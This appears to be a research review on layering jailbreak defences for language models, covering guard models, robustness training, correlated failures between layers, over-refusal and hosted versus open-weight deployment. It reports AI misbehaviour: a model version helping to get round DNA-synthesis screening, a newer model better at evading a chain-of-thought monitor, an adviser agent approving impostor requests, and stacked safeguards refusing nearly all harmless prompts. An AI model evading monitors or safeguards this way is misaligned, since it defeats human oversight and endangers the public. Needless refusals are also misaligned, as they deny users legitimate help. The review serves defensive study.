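The fix cut the average rate of reversed verdicts across seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4% and hardly changed accuracy on unaltered answers. In WildGuard, disabling about 9% of its parts cut the rate from 37.7% to 2.9%. The fix also worked when the phrases came in the middle or at the end of an answer, although the search had used only phrases at the start. It worked less well on the smaller GuardReasoner, where the rate was still 11.7%. The tests used the same three phrases as the search, so protection against other phrases is less certain.

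Lenin and colleagues address the problem in the training data instead. In their first training set, only 2% of the harmful answers contained any safe text before the harm began. The resulting guard mostly classified the prompt and ignored the answer. Given pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one harmful, it classified both correctly in only 14% of pairs. The researchers then added 106,043 answers, pairing every safe answer with a harmful one to the same prompt. Half of the harmful answers opened with safe text, such as a refusal or a caveat. The guard's average F1 on six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false alarms fell by 38%. Some of that gain may not carry over to new data, because the researchers used the guard's errors on the same benchmarks to decide what kinds of answers to add.

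## How much protection is gained by combining defences

A developer can use both guards and training. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring, a strategy known as defence in depth. An attack then has to get past every layer. This helps less if the layers miss the same attacks.

### Why miss rates don't simply multiply

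The usual case for layers rests on multiplication, as in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). If layer *i* misses an attack with probability *m*ᵢ and the layers fail independently, the chance that all of them miss it is

Π *m*ᵢ

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows that the protection gained by combining defences depends heavily on whether they fail independently. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together in only one case in ten billion. If they always fail in the same cases, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and combining them gives no more protection than using one.

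Real layers usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose two layers face the same inputs and miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of them. The share that both miss is exactly

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. If *ρ* is zero, only the product is left. A positive *ρ* means that the layers tend to miss the same inputs, and a negative one means that each tends to catch what the other misses. Because the share that both miss can't exceed the smaller of *p*₁ and *p*₂, *ρ* can reach 1 only if the two layers miss equally often.

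Failures can be correlated even if the layers have nothing in common, because some attacks are stronger than others. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of a set of prompts are weak and half are strong. Each of two layers misses 2% of the weak prompts and 50% of the strong ones, and the layers fail independently within each half. Each layer then misses 26% of all prompts, and multiplying the two rates gives an estimate that 6.8% will get past both. The true figure is 12.5%, and an attacker who sends only strong prompts succeeds 25% of the time.

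Designers sometimes treat differences between layers as evidence that the layers fail independently. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots, multiplies miss rates estimated from the literature and gets a combined miss rate of 0.045% for one type of attack in the ideal case. It also gives figures adjusted for correlation, but it argues that the correlation is low because the layers come from different fields, such as network security and aviation safety. Only testing the layers on the same attacks could show whether the correlation is low.

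### GPT-4 and its shadow model

SelfDefend's results allow such a test because Wang, Wu and colleagues measured the target model, the shadow model and the two together on the same prompts. The table covers GPT-4 in both roles with the direct detection prompt. The paper reports the three measured rates but not the predictions or correlations, which come from applying the formula to those rates.

| Attack | Target fails | Shadow model misses | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, measured | *ρ* |
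|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 33% | 11% | 3.6% | 10% | 0.43 |
| TAP | 31% | 10% | 3.1% | 8% | 0.35 |
| Puzzler | 90% | 27% | 24.3% | 26% | 0.13 |
| DrAttack | 74% | 5% | 3.7% | 4% | 0.03 |
| Bengali prompts | 7.6% | 14.2% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 0.01 |

For PAIR, the calculation is

*ρ* = (0.10 − 0.036) / √(0.33 × 0.67 × 0.11 × 0.89) ≈ 0.43

which is close to 0.50, the highest value possible with these two miss rates. Of the 100 PAIR prompts, 11 got past the shadow model, and 10 of those also got past the target. GPT-4 refused two thirds of all the PAIR prompts but only one of the 11 that the shadow model had missed. Adding the shadow model was still worthwhile, since it cut the attack success rate from 33% to 10%. But multiplication would have predicted a rate of about 4%.

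About four of the 315 Bengali prompts got past both layers, close to the three or four expected if the layers failed independently. With so few failures, a modest correlation could easily go unnoticed.

The PAIR and Bengali results are also based on different measures of success. The PAIR rates come from the search for refusal phrases. For the Bengali prompts, GPT-4 judged whether the reply fulfilled the harmful request, so an irrelevant answer to a misunderstood question counted as a failure for the attacker. Scoring may therefore explain part of the gap between 0.43 and 0.01. None of these attacks was aimed at the shadow model, whereas an attacker who targeted both layers would look for prompts that both miss.

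### Seven safeguards on two target models

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the idea more thoroughly, with seven safeguards on Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B. The safeguards were:

- a perplexity filter
- a statistical check for odd tokens
- a guard model with 8 billion parameters
- two activation probes, one in an early layer of the target and one in a middle layer
- a system prompt that encourages refusals
- a vote over altered copies of the prompt, as in SmoothLLM

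The main attack used a genetic algorithm to build prompts for 100 harmful requests, and the researchers ran it three times against each safeguard.

They separate three things that are easy to confuse: whether two safeguards are vulnerable on the same topics, whether they fail on the same prompt, and how often an attacker beats the whole system. For example, one prompt about a topic might get past only the filter, and another only the guard. Both safeguards are then vulnerable on that topic, but neither prompt gets past both. The formula above applies only to failures on the same prompt.

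#### Shared topics and shared prompts

On Vicuna, the safeguards other than the guard model were vulnerable on much the same topics, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 between pairs. Most of this overlap arose because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, rather than because the safeguards shared a blind spot. When the researchers ran the attack repeatedly on Vicuna with no safeguards, the results of different runs had an average correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards exceeded that by more than chance could explain. Allowing for the differences between requests removed 71% of the average correlation.

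To study failures on the same prompt, the researchers ran every safeguard on 800 attack prompts. The guard model blocked 786, the middle probe blocked 30, the check for odd tokens blocked 7, and the perplexity filter and the early probe blocked none. The filter and the early probe had a correlation of exactly 1, but only because both failed on every prompt.

The weak safeguards worked well on some kinds of prompt. The same filter, at the same threshold, blocked every prompt with a machine-optimised string attached, and the middle probe blocked 89% of plain harmful requests. This helps little against an attacker who can switch to fluent prose.

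#### Attacks on the whole system

The researchers then ran the attack against combinations of safeguards. For comparison, they used the tests of each safeguard alone to predict each combination's attack success rate, counting the requests on which all of its safeguards had failed. The attack success rate against Vicuna without safeguards was 74%.

| Safeguards | Best single safeguard | Predicted for the combination | Measured |
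|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and odd-token check | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Middle probe and refusal prompt | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Odd-token check and vote | 65% | 59% | 66% |
| All except the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| All seven | 3% | 2% | 2% |

None of the four pairs of safeguards did better than the stronger of the two alone. The six safeguards other than the guard model did better together than the best of them alone, but the gain was less than half of what the separate tests predicted. Adding those six to the guard model made no measurable difference.

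Multiplying the six separate attack success rates would have predicted 14% instead of the measured 57%. Besides ignoring correlation, this calculation counts Vicuna's own refusals six times, because each rate already includes them. Multiplying attack success rates from different papers can introduce the same error.

The 3% success rate against the guard model also depended on the attack, and it was 19% when another language model wrote the jailbreaks. The genetic algorithm combined stock sentences that the guard recognised as a jailbreak, while the language model reworded the request so that it seemed harmless. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of these attempts still failed, but the same attack succeeded only 22% of the time with no safeguard, so the guard prevented few of its successes. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the guard, because the searches against safeguards started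 from prompts produced by the search on the undefended model.

#### False refusals

A harmless request gets an answer only if every layer lets it through. If the layers refuse harmless requests independently at rates *f*ᵢ, the system refuses a share

1 − Π(1 − *f*ᵢ)

Here correlation is helpful, since layers that reject the same harmless requests refuse fewer in total.

On 100 harmless prompts matched to the harmful ones, the safeguards separately refused between 8% and 39%; Vicuna itself refused the fewest, at 8%. Sixty of the prompts were refused by at least one safeguard, fewer than the 81 expected if the safeguards refused independently, so they tended to refuse the same prompts. But the combined system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. The refusal prompt and the vote both change how the target model answers, and together they caused refusals that neither caused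 separately.

The full system refused 398 of 400 prompts from OR-Bench. Five of its seven safeguards barely reduced the main attack's success, so an operator who used all seven would have gained very little extra protection and made the chatbot almost useless on sensitive subjects.

#### What the small, old targets limit

Both target models date from 2023 and have 7 billion parameters. The guard model is larger than either, which is unusual. Vicuna has weak safety training and answers most of the attack prompts, so it adds little protection of its own. The Vicuna results therefore can't show how well a guard complements a target that has had robustness training.

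Llama 2, by contrast, refused half of the matched harmless prompts even without any safeguard, and the attack succeeded only about 15% of the time. Because there were so few successes, the correlation between repeated runs of the attack varied from 0.17 to 0.50, too widely to be a useful basis for comparison. The seven safeguards together stopped all 300 attacks on Llama 2, but they also refused every harmless prompt. Without the guard model, the attack success rate was 6%, while the rate predicted from separate tests was 1%, so the predicted rate again made the combination look safer than it was.

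Current models resist simple attacks better and refuse fewer harmless requests. Measuring how their failures overlap with a guard model's would require stronger attacks, because a correlation can't be calculated for a layer that never fails. All the attacks here were single prompts, so the results don't cover multi-turn conversations or prompt injection.

### Ten attempts against a layered defence

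Layers also add less protection when an attacker can try again. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026), the layered defence marks the user's message as data and adds a safety reminder. The target model then reviews its own answer in a fresh context. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B on 300 harmful requests, with false refusals measured on XSTest.

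| Defence | Attack success, one fixed prompt | Attack success, up to ten adaptive attempts | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% |
| Reminder alone | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% |
| Marking alone | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% |

The layered defence stopped 71% of the successful attacks in the fixed test but only 39% when the attacker had ten attempts. It was still the best of the four defences, and most of its advantage over a single input defence came from reviewing the answer. But it doubled false refusals on Qwen and more than tripled them on Llama 3.1 8B, from 8.0% to 25.6%.

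Protection also depends on how the layers are connected. In an earlier version of the system, Bayoumi and colleagues tried to spare harmless requests by using a classifier to decide which prompts needed protection. The classifier labelled 116 of the 300 harmful prompts as safe, and those prompts accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. As with Anthropic's cascades, an attack may only have to get past the layer that decides whether the others run.

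### When another layer doesn't help

A defence that changes the prompt or the way the target model works can make an attack more likely to succeed. *Breaking the Assumptions* tests five defences against single-prompt jailbreaks on six open-weight models. In 11 of the 30 pairings of defence and model, the attack success rate was higher than with no defence. The largest increase was from 24% to 38%, with SmoothLLM on Microsoft's Phi-4.

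Many of these increases are probably noise. Five of the 11 occurred with defences that only block, so those defences can't have caused them. The perplexity filter flagged nothing, yet Phi-4's attack success rate was 11% with the filter, 13 percentage points lower than without it. Since a 13-point change can occur when a filter does nothing, SmoothLLM's 14-point increase is weak evidence of harm.

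The differences between target models are much clearer. Four of the six refused all 100 prompts without any defence, while IBM's Granite 4.1 answered 56. Granite and Phi-4 accounted for nearly all successful attacks under every defence. Against these prompts, choosing a target model with better safety training mattered more than adding any of the five defences.

#### The same guards with different target models

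*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested guards in a simulated nuclear power plant control room. Five agents, all running the same model, operate the plant while an attacker sends them messages over several turns. An attack succeeds if the plant loses one of its six critical safety functions, so no judge has to interpret text to decide the outcome. The ten optional guards include a check on where messages come from and a rule that some actions need a second person's approval.

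Turning on all ten guards lowered the attack success rate from 27.1% to 20.2% when GPT-5.4-mini ran the plant, but raised it from 36.4% to 38.5% when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. The researchers suggest that the guards respond to formal requests for action, whereas Haiku more often described harmful steps in ordinary prose that the guards did not recognise.

Each of these rates comes from about 288 sessions, so the 2.1-point rise for Haiku could easily be due to chance, and even the 6.9-point fall for GPT-5.4-mini is only borderline significant. The results suggest that the guards helped GPT-5.4-mini more than Haiku, but are only weak evidence that they harmed Haiku.

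The effect of adding a safety adviser, an agent that reviews the operators' decisions, also depended on the model. In the normal starting state with all the guards on, the adviser lowered GPT-5.4-mini's attack success rate from 20.8% to 1.4%. Haiku's rose from 33.3% to 43.1%, although chance could explain this rise too. The adviser ran on the same model as the operators. In the logs, the Haiku adviser approved many impostor requests that the GPT adviser vetoed.

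#### Reviewers of a different kind

A reviewer based on a different model may be less likely to share the operators' weaknesses. Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded attacks against four models, and each model failed against 9% to 12% of them. Fifty attacks beat at least one model, but none beat all four. The researchers call the failures nearly disjoint, but independent failures at these rates would produce similar results, with about 55 attacks beating at least one model and almost certainly none beating all four.

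Independence would still be valuable in a second reviewer. But the recorded attacks did not adapt to each model, and random differences between runs can also make failures overlap less.

Other evidence is less encouraging about using one language model to check another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes overlap more when the models are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base model. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested checks on agents' actions, without an adaptive attacker. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions, and 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. When a layer of fixed rules was combined with one judge, 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

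### Adding a guard to a trained target model

Training and guards are orthogonal in the sense that a developer can add either without changing the other. This doesn't show that they fail independently, because where a defence acts doesn't determine which attacks it misses. Karne found, for example, that a target model and a guard can miss the same softly worded request.

If the target model fails on a share *p* of attacks and *A* is the guard's recall on answered requests, the attack success rate of the whole system is

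*p*(1 − *A*)

In SelfDefend's PAIR test, GPT-4 alone would have answered 33% of the prompts. The shadow model flagged 89% of all the prompts but only 70% of those GPT-4 would have answered, so about 10% (0.33 × 0.30) got past both.

Training lowers *p*, but it can also lower *A*, because it changes which attacks are left for the guard to catch. Suppose a target model answers 40 of 100 attack prompts, and a guard catches 30 of those and misses 10. Training then reduces the number the target answers to 15. If the guard was already catching all 25 of the prompts that the target now refuses, the same 10 attacks still succeed, so training adds no protection. If the 25 include all 10 that the guard was missing, no attacks succeed. The target's attack success rate is 15% in both cases and the guard is the same, so testing the two separately would not reveal the difference.

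A guard is most likely to complement training when it uses information that the attacker can't easily influence. Google's user-instruction classifier, for example, is never shown the planted text. A guard also adds more if it catches attacks that training misses. Gemini 2.5's training worked best against attacks made of random tokens, so a perplexity filter would probably duplicate that protection, while a check on the agent's actions could catch some of the remaining attacks, which are written in prose.

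The guard and the target model are more likely to fail on the same attacks if the developer also uses the guard to select or reward the target's training answers, as Google did with the user-instruction classifier. This training can leave in place the harmful answers that the classifier wrongly approves, so they may make up a larger share of the trained model's remaining failures. Running the same classifier as a guard would then add less protection than one would expect from its results on the untrained model. A guard with different training data, or one that checks something else, would probably be a better second layer.

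To measure the gain from combining defences, a developer would have to test the target model with neither defence, with each alone and with both, adapting the attack to each setup. Shi and colleagues ran a similar test on Gemini and found that training added little protection once a warning was in place. However, the warning was not a guard model, and the trained and untrained models were from different generations.

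## How hosted and open-weight models use the two kinds of defence

The most capable models are hosted, meaning customers can reach them only through the developer's servers. Their developers train them to refuse dangerous requests and also put guards around them. Published results rarely separate the effects of the training from those of the guards, but a few compare the same model with and without its guards.

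### Anthropic: one model under two names

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, so anyone can use it. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos has guards too, but they are more permissive, mainly in those two fields. This lets Anthropic give trusted customers more of the model's abilities without training a second model.

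A system can pass a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Fable 5, the first version, did this, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) calls the less capable model a fallback. After a false alarm, the user still gets an answer, though a weaker one. The fallback also limits what an attacker can gain. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the blogger paddo (2026), reports that in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model, so the attackers got forbidden help only from a weaker model.

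The guards measurably reduce performance. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of coding agents, although according to paddo the tasks had nothing to do with hacking. Because the two models have identical weights, this gap is a better measure of the guards' effect than a comparison between different models would be.

Anthropic also looks for misuse after the model has answered. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a short instruction that the system adds after each of Claude's responses. Claude then reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. The check takes little extra compute because the conversation is still in the model's memory, as with STShield's one-token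 verdict.

At a 1% false positive rate, self-assessment on Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't account for harmful conversations that both missed. A model may also rate its own answers leniently, as Khullar and colleagues found. Still, Anthropic has used the method to uncover large-scale misuse that its other methods had missed and to improve its other classifiers.

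None of these figures measures how often attacks succeed against the model without guards, so they can't show how much protection comes from training. Outsiders can't easily find out by building a similar model either, because Anthropic did not disclose the size, architecture, training data or training methods of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when it launched them, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article about the launch.

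### OpenAI: testing the model with its classifiers off

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry on its own risk scale, according to the system card as reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). For the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described three kinds of protection against cyber misuse: training to refuse harmful requests more reliably, additional safeguards, and monitoring that can stop possibly unauthorised activity. It also planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers at first.

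The clearest evidence about how the layers work separately comes from biology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an independent assessment of several versions of the model with different safeguards. In one test, the model worked as an agent and had to try to get around the screening that companies use to avoid making dangerous DNA.

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
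|---|---|
| No biological safeguards of either kind | 0% |
| Early version, biology classifiers off | 2.1% |
| Updated version, biology classifiers off | 100% |
| Versions with all production safeguards | 100% |

Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request in this test even with the classifiers off, but the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra almost never refused. In some cases it swapped the dangerous input for a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio still considers this risky because the same help could work for a harmful input. OpenAI supplied the updated version after SecureBio reported the problem.

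The versions with production safeguards refused everything throughout the assessment, so testing only the whole system would have missed the fault. The fault matters because the model's own refusals are the only defence left if a jailbreak gets past the classifiers or OpenAI switches them off for trusted customers.

The 100% figures come from one fixed biology benchmark, so they don't measure how well either layer would hold up against an adaptive attack. There are also signs that training had not made the model robust in general. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said it changed which high-risk requests the model refuses after seeing the model's resistance to jailbreaks get worse. The system card's overview gives no figures for the decline, which Mowshowitz considers only partly fixed.

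OpenAI also uses guards to protect against misbehaviour by the model itself. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI began monitoring every external request in which the model used tools, which it says takes significant computing power. Such monitors may become less reliable as models improve. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading a monitor that reads the model's chain of thought.

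### Updating a guard and retraining a model

When someone finds a new attack, a developer can generate similar examples and retrain a small classifier on them. Retraining the target model usually takes longer, because it can change any of the model's answers and the developer has to test them again.

Anthropic updated the guard on Fable 5 after a jailbreak. It suspended access to the model on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page for the system card. The jailbreak had prompted the export controls. By 1 July the model was back with a new classifier that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases", Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic already knew about this attack, so the figure is little evidence of how well the classifier would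 block a new one.

Users complained that the model had become less intelligent. By paddo's account, an outside benchmarking firm then found that the weights had not changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A quick fix can therefore divert a lot of legitimate work, but a developer can loosen a guard just as quickly. In August, Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology safeguards and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The company expected the biggest difference on everyday questions, such as what a lab result means. The announcement calls this a large reduction in false positives, but the 85% figure covers all fallbacks, including any that were justified.

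The GPT-6.2 Astra case suggests that changing the target model may not always be slow. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October and received the updated model on 6 November. SecureBio doesn't explain in its summary what OpenAI changed. The change could have been a short round of extra training or something simpler, such as new instructions in the system prompt.

OpenAI released the model 18 days after SecureBio's warning, and Fable 5 returned 19 days after its suspension. Neither period measures how long the repair took, since Anthropic also had to satisfy the government and OpenAI was already preparing a release. The better argument for guards is that the developer can change them while millions of people are using the model, without changing the model itself. OpenAI made its correction before release, when no customer depended on the old behaviour.

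### Models that anyone can run

A developer of an open-weight model can put guards around its own hosted service, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without those guards. Robustness training is harder to undo, although further fine-tuning can remove refusals, as Microsoft's single-prompt experiment showed.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had weak protection even before anyone tampered with it. British and US government evaluators tested it in July 2026. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or carry out offensive cyber operations, according to Forkast, a news site. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for leading US models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

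The hosted models were clearly more capable, but Britain's AI Security Institute warned against taking comfort from the gap. The Decoder quotes the institute as saying that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. A hosted model's developer can respond to a new attack with a new classifier, as Anthropic did, but old copies of an open-weight model remain in use whatever its developer releases later.

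One response is to delay releasing the weights. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, did this with GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A delay gives defenders time to fix their software, but it doesn't make the model safer once people can download it.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Moonshot tried to make the next version less capable of hacking. Filtering the training data is meant to stop a model from acquiring an ability, whereas refusal training teaches it not to use one it has. If filtering works, a jailbreak cannot bring out the ability, and the protection does not depend on a guard model that someone could remove.

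Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed its model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it this. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general data for mid-training (a stage between pretraining and the final training) and in the tasks for reinforcement learning. It removed this material from both and kept the general coding tasks.

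Moonshot then compared the result with a version trained without the cuts. In each test task, the model received a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It had three attempts to write an exploit that let it run arbitrary code. The software included the Linux kernel, and its usual protections were switched on.

| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
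|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% |

These figures are Moonshot's own, and *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports them. The filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it removed less than 10 of the 57 points that the score would otherwise have gained from K3 to K3.1 Pro, so most of the improvement seems to have come from training that Moonshot kept. Writing an exploit draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, so a developer probably can't remove much more of this ability without making the model worse at coding.

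Moonshot's stated aim was only to keep an open release from extending what the most capable models can do. It argues that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open models help defenders, such as teams that check old code for flaws. Maier points out that outsiders can't verify the comparison with closed models because the benchmark is internal. An attacker who wanted an open model to find such flaws could choose DeepSeek's, which did better on Moonshot's test.

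Filtering training data may work better for specialised knowledge than for a general skill. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch without text related to biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, far more than models protected by later safety training did. But they could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

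That durability may not carry over to K3.1 Pro. Moonshot built the model on Kimi K3 and applied the new filtering only after pretraining, so K3.1 Pro started with whatever K3 had already learned about security. Moonshot's scores also don't measure the model after further training. The 90.5% for the unfiltered version suggests that someone with similar security data could restore much of the lost ability. The main obstacle would be the cost of training a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters.

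### Building on someone else's model

A business that builds a product on a hosted model depends on the provider's training and guards but controls neither. It can add its own guard that reads the model's text inputs and outputs. It usually can't add an activation probe, because the provider doesn't expose the model's activations.

The provider's dedicated guards cover the harms that worry the provider most, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They don't enforce a business's rules, such as a bank's rule against discussing another customer's account, so the business's own guard is most useful for these. A second general filter for harmful content would catch many of the same requests as the provider's and could add false alarms.

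The business also knows things that the provider may not, such as what the user is allowed to do and which text came from outside. If the product is an agent, the business can use this knowledge to check each action before it runs. Google's user-instruction classifier made this kind of check without access to the target model's weights. Ordinary code is enough to enforce a fixed rule, such as a limit on payments.

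The provider can change the system at any time. A company that used Fable 5 in the summer of 2026 would have lost access in June, regained it with a new classifier by July, and seen far fewer biology fallbacks in August, all without changing its own software. Such a company needs a fixed set of harmless requests and known attacks to rerun after every update. It may also need to adjust its guard's threshold if the target model's refusals have changed.

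An organisation that qualifies for Mythos gets a model with more permissive guards, so more of the protection depends on the model's refusals and on the organisation's own controls over who can use it. A business that runs an open-weight model on its own servers gets no guard from a provider. It can install one, and its customers can't remove it because they reach the model only through the business's service.
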